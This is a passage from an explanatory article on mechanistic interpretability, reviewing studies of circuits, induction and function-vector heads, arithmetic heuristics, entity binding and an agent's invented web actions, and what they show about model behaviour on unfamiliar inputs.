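and the brackets mean rounding down. For $\tau = 0.95$ and $p = 0.9$, the ratio is 5.67, so the guarantee covers five changes. Each run then uses only about a tenth of the examples. With $p = 0.5$, the ratio is 0.86 and the guarantee covers no changes at all.

The guarantee covers which components belong to the circuit, not whether the circuit matches the model on new inputs. It is also narrow compared with most distribution shifts. In this calculation it allows for only five replaced examples, but moving from one kind of input to another can replace every example in the dataset.

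The evidence on new inputs comes from experiments on image classifiers. Anani and colleagues report that certified circuits were up to 56 per cent more accurate than ordinary ones on shifted images, with up to 41 per cent fewer neurons. But a more accurate circuit is not always more faithful to the model. In their main example, the certified circuit for recognising crocodiles leaves out an unstable neuron that responds to birds. If the full model misclassifies an image because of that neuron, the certified circuit may classify the image correctly and so fail to explain the mistake.

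### Predicting errors without reproducing them

The strongest positive evidence comes from Huang and colleagues, who tried to predict whether a language model's answers are right. Their five tasks were indirect object identification, judging whether a price lies within a range, recalling facts, answering multiple-choice exam questions, and following instructions. For each task, they changed either details that should not matter, such as the currency symbol, or the inputs themselves, such as the language of the names. These changes lowered the models' accuracy.

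Huang and colleagues compared two methods based on causal features with two common alternatives. The first, *counterfactual simulation*, copies a key quantity into runs on other inputs and checks whether the model's answer changes to match. The second, *value probing*, measures how clearly the internal vectors encode one value of the quantity rather than another. In the price task, for example, an internal vector near the boundary between "above the lower limit" and "below it" suggests that the answer is unreliable. The alternatives were the model's confidence and probes trained on internal vectors without checking whether the model uses the information in them.

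The causal methods were about as good as the model's confidence or slightly better in distribution, and clearly better than the alternatives out of distribution. Counterfactual simulation, the stronger of the two causal methods, produced the average out-of-distribution gain of 13.84 per cent.

This is compatible with the finding that circuits miss most errors, because Huang and colleagues predict only whether an answer is wrong, not which wrong answer the model gives or why. An explanation that covers only a model's successes can still help predict whether an answer is wrong. Suppose a researcher flags every prompt on which GPT-2 small and the 26-head circuit choose different names. Because the circuit doesn't reproduce most of the model's errors, the table's figures imply that this flags about 750 of the 884 errors, along with about 496 of the 99,116 right answers. Roughly 60 per cent of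 the flagged answers are wrong, compared with 0.9 per cent of all answers.

This use fails if the explanation stops working where the model still succeeds. In the code experiments of Friedman and colleagues, the simplified induction head disagreed with up to 39 per cent of the model's correct predictions on repeated words in a new language, so flagging every disagreement there would produce many false alarms. The two sets of results may differ partly because the researchers chose features differently. Singular value decomposition keeps the directions that vary most on the training data, whether or not they affect the answer, while Huang and colleagues choose directions by their effect on the answer.

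Counterfactual simulation has a different weakness, because it relies on the assumption that an answer is probably right if the model computed it in the usual way. When the gaps are unequal, a model that follows the midpoint shortcut still computes its answer in the usual way, but returns a filler. If the experimenter had identified the retrieved token as the key quantity, copying it into other runs would reproduce the model's answer, and the method would wrongly predict that the answer was right.

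## Evidence from pretrained language models

Tests of pretrained language models rarely compare inputs known to be inside the training distribution with inputs known to be outside it, because outsiders usually cannot inspect the training data. Llama 3 (2024), for example, was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, which outsiders cannot search for a given input.

Researchers test pretrained language models on inputs that are probably unlike the training data, such as prompts with rare words, arbitrary symbols in place of familiar names, or a changed format. A lower score on these inputs does not prove that the model followed a shortcut, because the changes can also make the task itself harder. For example, a rare word may split into more tokens, and an odd format may leave the task unclear.

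Using random tokens avoids part of this problem. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ sequences of ten tokens, so a randomly drawn one almost certainly never occurred in training. But ordinary text often repeats itself, so a prompt that repeats a random sequence still has a familiar structure.

Unknown training data can also hide a failure. If a test question and its answer occur in the training text, which researchers call *contamination*, the model may simply recall the answer. Suppose a model has memorised a share $c$ of a test and gets a share $a$ of new questions right. Its score is then

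$$c + (1-c)\,a$$

If a model has memorized the answers to 40 per cent of the test questions and gets half of the others right, it scores 70 per cent on the test but only 50 per cent on new questions. Changing the numbers in each question would reveal this gap, as long as the change also alters the answer. Because contamination can raise a score in this way, a success is harder to interpret than a failure.

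### The case for induction heads

Olsson and colleagues proposed in 2022 that induction heads perform most in-context learning in language models of every size. They measured in-context learning as the drop in a model's loss from the 50th token of a text to the 500th. Their evidence comes from 34 transformers and more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads, and it is much stronger for small models than for large ones.

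In small models without MLPs, ablating the induction heads removed almost all of the improvement between the two positions. Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture by adding smeared keys, which let one-layer models perform induction. Ordinary one-layer models never develop much in-context learning, but the ones with smeared keys did. In deeper models, smeared keys made the improvement appear earlier in training.

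Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their full-scale models. Their main evidence for these models is that induction heads and in-context learning appeared together, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens. In that window, the improvement in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4. But they had only about 15 snapshots of each model, and other mechanisms that combine heads from different layers could have formed at the same time. They raise this alternative themselves and describe the evidence for these models as correlational.

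In the opening of a Harry Potter novel, "Mrs" is followed by "Dursley" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears, so a model that uses induction, copying what followed earlier occurrences of a word, will tend to get "Potter" wrong. During the same window of training, the model became worse at predicting "Potter" because it predicted the first token of "Dursley" instead. This error shows that the model had begun to copy, but not how much of its in-context learning depends on copying.

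Some induction heads in a model with 13 billion parameters also did more than copy. One attended to the corresponding word in another language. Another, given lines such as "April frog: 0", in which the number depended on the types of the two words, placed about 65 per cent of its attention on earlier lines of the right type. Both heads met the definition of an induction head on repeated random tokens. Ablating such a head removes all its functions, so a resulting drop in accuracy would not show that the loss of copying caused it.

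### Heads that carry the task

Many researchers measure in-context learning by *few-shot accuracy*, which is how often a model answers correctly after a few worked examples. For example, given the prompt "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", the model should answer "Cairo". Literal induction cannot produce this answer because "Cairo" does not appear in the prompt.

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with *function-vector heads*. A function vector is an internal vector that represents a task, and adding it to a model's computation can make the model perform the task without useful examples. To find the heads that carry such vectors, Yin and Steinhardt shuffled the answers in the worked examples, replaced one head's output with its average output on intact examples, and measured how much the probability of the right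 answer rose.

Of 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, from the GPT-2 (2019), Pythia (2023) and Llama 2 (2023) families, seven had no head that ranked in the top 2 per cent for both induction and function vectors. However, the leading function-vector heads also had higher induction scores than about 90 to 95 per cent of heads. An experimenter who ablates many induction heads can therefore ablate function-vector heads by accident.

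To separate the effects of induction heads and function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt ablated each type while sparing the top heads of the other. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating induction heads then lowered few-shot accuracy about as little as ablating random heads, while ablating function-vector heads still lowered it substantially. On the loss measure of Olsson and colleagues, ablating induction heads had the larger effect in models above 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank in larger models.

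The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt selected these heads by their effect on answers to few-shot tasks, although they used different tasks for the final test. They selected induction heads by attention pattern, but a head can attend to the right token and still contribute little to the output. Selecting induction heads by their effect on copying would make the comparison fairer.

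In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at about step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction may be a stepping stone to the more complex function-vector mechanism. Testing this requires changing the training, because one mechanism can appear before another without being necessary for it.

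### Training that discourages copying

In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained two language models with a billion parameters each on the same text. For one model, they excluded a token from the loss if it and the token before it had already occurred as a pair in the context. If "Mrs Dursley" had appeared earlier, for example, predicting "Dursley" after another "Mrs" did not count towards the loss. The rule excluded 31.7 per cent of tokens.

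This penalises induction as well as removing the reward for it. If "Mrs" occurs again and the next token still counts towards the loss, that token has not yet followed "Mrs" in the context. Copying the token that followed "Mrs" earlier is therefore always wrong where the loss still applies. This may explain why, in the model trained this way, six of the ten heads with the strongest induction attention lowered the probability of the token that induction would copy, compared with two of ten in the ordinary model.

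At the end of training, the model with repeated pairs excluded had 66 per cent lower accuracy on repeated random tokens than the ordinary model. The drop was due to which tokens were excluded rather than how many. After 5,000 steps, this model copied with 13.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 93.7 per cent for the ordinary model and 93.5 per cent for a control model with the same number of tokens excluded at random.

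Şahin and colleagues then tested few-shot accuracy on 34 tasks that require an answer from outside the prompt. Some of these tasks have few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the worked examples anyway. In a second version of the test, they removed every example with the same answer as the question. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

| Tasks | Ordinary model | Copying discouraged | Ordinary model, answer removed | Copying discouraged, answer removed |
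|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 34 | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |
| 8 translation tasks | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| 3 sentence-level tasks | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |

The two models were about equally accurate in the first version, so few-shot learning did not require strong copying. Function-vector heads also developed in the second model, even though only one of its 128 heads ever had an induction attention score above 80 per cent, compared with twelve in the ordinary model. If function-vector heads need induction to develop first, a much weaker form of it is enough.

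The drop from 39.2 to 4.7 per cent suggests that the ordinary model often copied an answer from the examples, but the test probably exaggerates how often. When a task has only two possible answers, removing the right one leaves examples that all show the wrong one. Those examples would mislead a model that learns from them, even if it never copied. The overall accuracies are also low. The main comparison uses one random seed, although two more seeds and a pair of 2.8-billion-parameter models showed similar trends.

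The experiment also showed that the original loss measure, the improvement between the 50th and 500th tokens, mainly tracks copying, which is common in text. In the model that Şahin and colleagues discouraged from copying, this improvement shrank during training while few-shot accuracy grew. When they counted only tokens that induction could not predict, the ordinary model no longer showed a sudden jump. The hypothesis of Olsson and colleagues is therefore well supported for the copying part of in-context learning, but the later evidence counts against it for few-shot tasks in models above a billion parameters.

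### More than one way to copy

Even copying can use different heads for different kinds of text. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (*The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, 2025) distinguish heads that copy the next token from *concept induction heads*, which copy whole words. They found the concept induction heads by patching a head's output just before a word begins and checking whether this raised the probability of the word's second token. These heads tend to attend to the last token of a word, where models often store its meaning.

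In Llama 2 7B (2023), ablating the token-copying heads damaged the copying of random tokens but not translation. Ablating the concept heads damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms but not verbatim copying. The model could still copy lists of English words after either ablation, because either set of heads can produce the same output. A test on English words therefore cannot show which heads a model relies on, but a test on random tokens can, because they have no meaning for the concept heads to copy.

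With 32 token-copying heads ablated, Llama 2 sometimes paraphrased a sentence it should have repeated. Llama 3 8B rewrote a loop in a Python program as a shorter expression. Feucht and colleagues chose 32 because ablating that many heads produced this effect without completely stopping the copying, so the examples illustrate the second route but do not measure how often models use it. The ablations gave similar results in Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B (both 2024) and less clear results in Pythia 6.9B (2023).

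Induction heads can also differ in which matches they attend to. Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, gave Qwen2.5-1.5B (2024) a phrase from Shakespeare seven times in a row. In one layer, one induction head attended mostly to the latest repetition, another to the first, and a third to all of them about equally. Two definitions of induction differ in whether they use the latest match or average over all matches, and the first and third of these heads differ in the same way.

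Saanum and Schulz then scrambled the order of the tokens in the third repetition, and two heads almost stopped attending to that repetition. In another test, they mixed three scrambled versions of the phrase, each appearing three times. One head at first spread its attention over all earlier versions, then attended mainly to copies of the current one. Saanum and Schulz suggest that the head may adapt in response to prediction errors.

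A simpler mechanism could explain most of this. A head that matches the last two tokens instead of one would skip a scrambled copy, because scrambling usually changes a token's neighbours. Attention could also be spread out early on because some versions had not yet occurred, leaving no correct copy to attend to. Saanum and Schulz examined attention patterns without ablating the heads, so it is unclear whether these preferences affect the model's predictions.

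### Arithmetic from many partial rules

Researchers can vary arithmetic prompts systematically even if they do not know a model's training data. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues did this with prompts such as "226 − 68 =" in Llama 3 8B. They kept the numbers and answers between 0 and 1,000 so that each was a single token. Using activation patching, they found that a few attention heads carry the numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLPs in the upper half of the network produce the answer.

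Researchers varied both numbers in arithmetic problems and recorded how strongly each important MLP neuron responded. One neuron responded to subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of those results. Others responded when one of the two numbers fell in a certain range. No single neuron identifies 158 as the answer to 226 − 68, but many raise its score slightly. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance.

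Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism a *bag of heuristics*. Their program assigned a neuron to a pattern if the prompts that activated the neuron most overlapped by at least 60 per cent with those the pattern predicted. It assigned 91 per cent of the most important neurons to at least one pattern. They also ablated the neurons for one pattern at a time and compared the model's accuracy on prompts that did and did not fit the pattern. They conclude that the combination of heuristics explains most of the model's accuracy.

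Other researchers use trigonometry to describe how language models do arithmetic. According to Nikankin and colleagues, Zhou et al. (2024) found that models fine-tuned on addition use Fourier features, which repeat at regular intervals along the number line. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) proposed that language models add using a version of the clock algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues accept the Fourier features as part of a more complex mechanism.

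The two descriptions can overlap. Suppose one neuron responds to every answer that ends in 8, and another to answers from 150 to 159. Together they single out 158. The first neuron follows a simple heuristic, but its response also repeats every ten numbers, as a Fourier feature would. Several such neurons with different periods could identify an answer much as the circles of different frequencies do in McCracken and colleagues' account. To distinguish the descriptions, researchers would have to determine how earlier layers produce a neuron's response, for example whether they rotate an angle or combine separately learned cases.

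A bag of heuristics is still an algorithm, and its OOD behaviour depends on which inputs the heuristics cover. Nikankin and colleagues found the circuit from prompts that the model answered correctly, so its faithfulness of 0.96 applies to the model's successes. Studying wrong answers would help to distinguish heuristics from a periodic mechanism. Errors near the edges of the neurons' ranges would favour heuristics, while errors that share a remainder with the right answer would favour a periodic mechanism. Only 501,501 additions have both numbers and their sum between 0 and 1,000, so a researcher could test them all.

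### Retrieving one item from a long list

Entity binding is how a model keeps track of which entities go together. A typical test prompt is "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?" Earlier studies with two or three pairs found a positional mechanism, in which the model identifies the second pair as the relevant one and then retrieves the answer from that pair. This became an accepted explanation of entity binding, but changing the length of the list exposed a limit in it.

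In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested this explanation against two others. A *lexical* mechanism uses the name in the question to find the item bound to it. A *reflexive* mechanism uses a pointer to the answer itself. All three give the same answer on an ordinary prompt, so the researchers constructed two prompts for which the mechanisms would give different answers under activation patching.

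| Prompt | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ann, ale | Joe, jam | Pete, pie | Tim, tea | What does Tim love? |
| Source of the patch | Joe, ale | Ann, pie | Pete, jam | Tim, tea | What does Ann love? |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran the original prompt but replaced the vector at its last position with the one from the second prompt. The answer changes from tea to jam if this vector encodes "second pair", to ale if it encodes "Ann", and to pie if it points to "pie". The answer could also become pie if the vector already contained the finished answer, so they test for this separately.

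With 20 groups of items in Gemma 2 2B (2024), the positional mechanism determined the answer near the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it explained only about 20 per cent of answers, and the lexical and reflexive mechanisms had more influence. When none of the three mechanisms predicted the answer, it often came from a group close to the patched position, so the model still had imprecise positional information. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found similar patterns in nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families (all 2024), with 2 to 72 billion parameters. A combination of the three mechanisms predicted the models' output probabilities with 95 per cent agreement.

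The experiment measures which of the three mechanisms prevails when they conflict, so the figure of 20 per cent is not an error rate. The patch makes the mechanisms point to different groups, while on an ordinary prompt they all point to the same one. An imprecise positional signal therefore need not cause a wrong answer if the other mechanisms compensate. However, the explanation based only on position clearly fails on longer lists.

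### An agent that invents buttons

Explanations are harder to test when a model acts over several steps. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (2024) as it used live websites. At each step, the model had to choose from a list of possible actions. Of its 2,071 actions, 32.6 per cent were not on the list, and these often involved a search box that the page did not have.

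One possible explanation is that the model learned a shortcut, such as "look for a search box", that works on many websites. Aghzal and colleagues took steps where the model had chosen the correct action, removed that action from the list, and ran the steps again. The model invented an action in 38 per cent of cases, which suggests that it sometimes follows a plan regardless of the page. In most cases, however, it adjusted to the new list.

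A probe could partly predict these errors before the model wrote anything. Given one invented and one valid action, it ranked the invented one as riskier 80 per cent of the time. The researchers then *steered* the model by shifting its internal vectors along a direction that a similar probe had found. This corrected 85 per cent of invented actions but made 7 per cent of valid ones invalid. If those rates held for the whole dataset, the share of invented actions would fall from 32.6 to about 10 per cent. A corrected action exists on the page but may still be useless for the task.

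When Aghzal and colleagues presented the same actions as a numbered list instead of in JSON, a structured data format, the probe became less accurate and steering lost much of its effect. The probe's direction therefore reflected the format as well as the error. Adjusting particular attention heads and MLP layers corrected at most 8.9 per cent of invented actions. These results support using the probe as a warning signal in the format it was trained on, but they do not identify the rule that leads the model to invent an action.

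### Benchmark scores and tools

Several algorithms can give the right answers to most questions on a reasoning benchmark, so a high score does not show which one a model's weights implement. Contamination of the training data with test questions can also raise the score without any of these algorithms. Writing out the steps changes the computation that the weights have to perform. To subtract 68 from 226 in writing, a model can handle one digit at a time, and a few memorised facts about digits may be enough for each step.

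When a model uses tools, a correct answer is even weaker evidence of what its weights have learned. If the model writes a program and a computer runs it, the answer to 226 − 68 can be right even if the model can't subtract. The model only has to translate the question into code and copy the result. That may be enough for someone who just wants the right answer, but it doesn't show how the model would subtract without the tool. Likewise, a failure without the tool gives little evidence about how the whole system performs. An experimenter can separate the model's ability from the tool's by switching the tool off, or by returning a wrong result and checking whether the model detects the error.

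The same problem limits what we can learn about these explanations from newer models. The pretrained models in the experiments on arithmetic, entity binding and web actions date from 2024 or earlier. If a model from 2026 answered all of those prompts correctly, it might use a more general algorithm, a larger set of heuristics or the same mechanisms with less noise. Barez and colleagues use the term *interpretability gap* for the difference between what models can do and what researchers know about how they do it. This gap can widen when scores improve but researchers' understanding does not. Repeating the patching experiment with 20 or more groups of items on a newer model would show whether its positional signal still becomes imprecise in the middle of the list.
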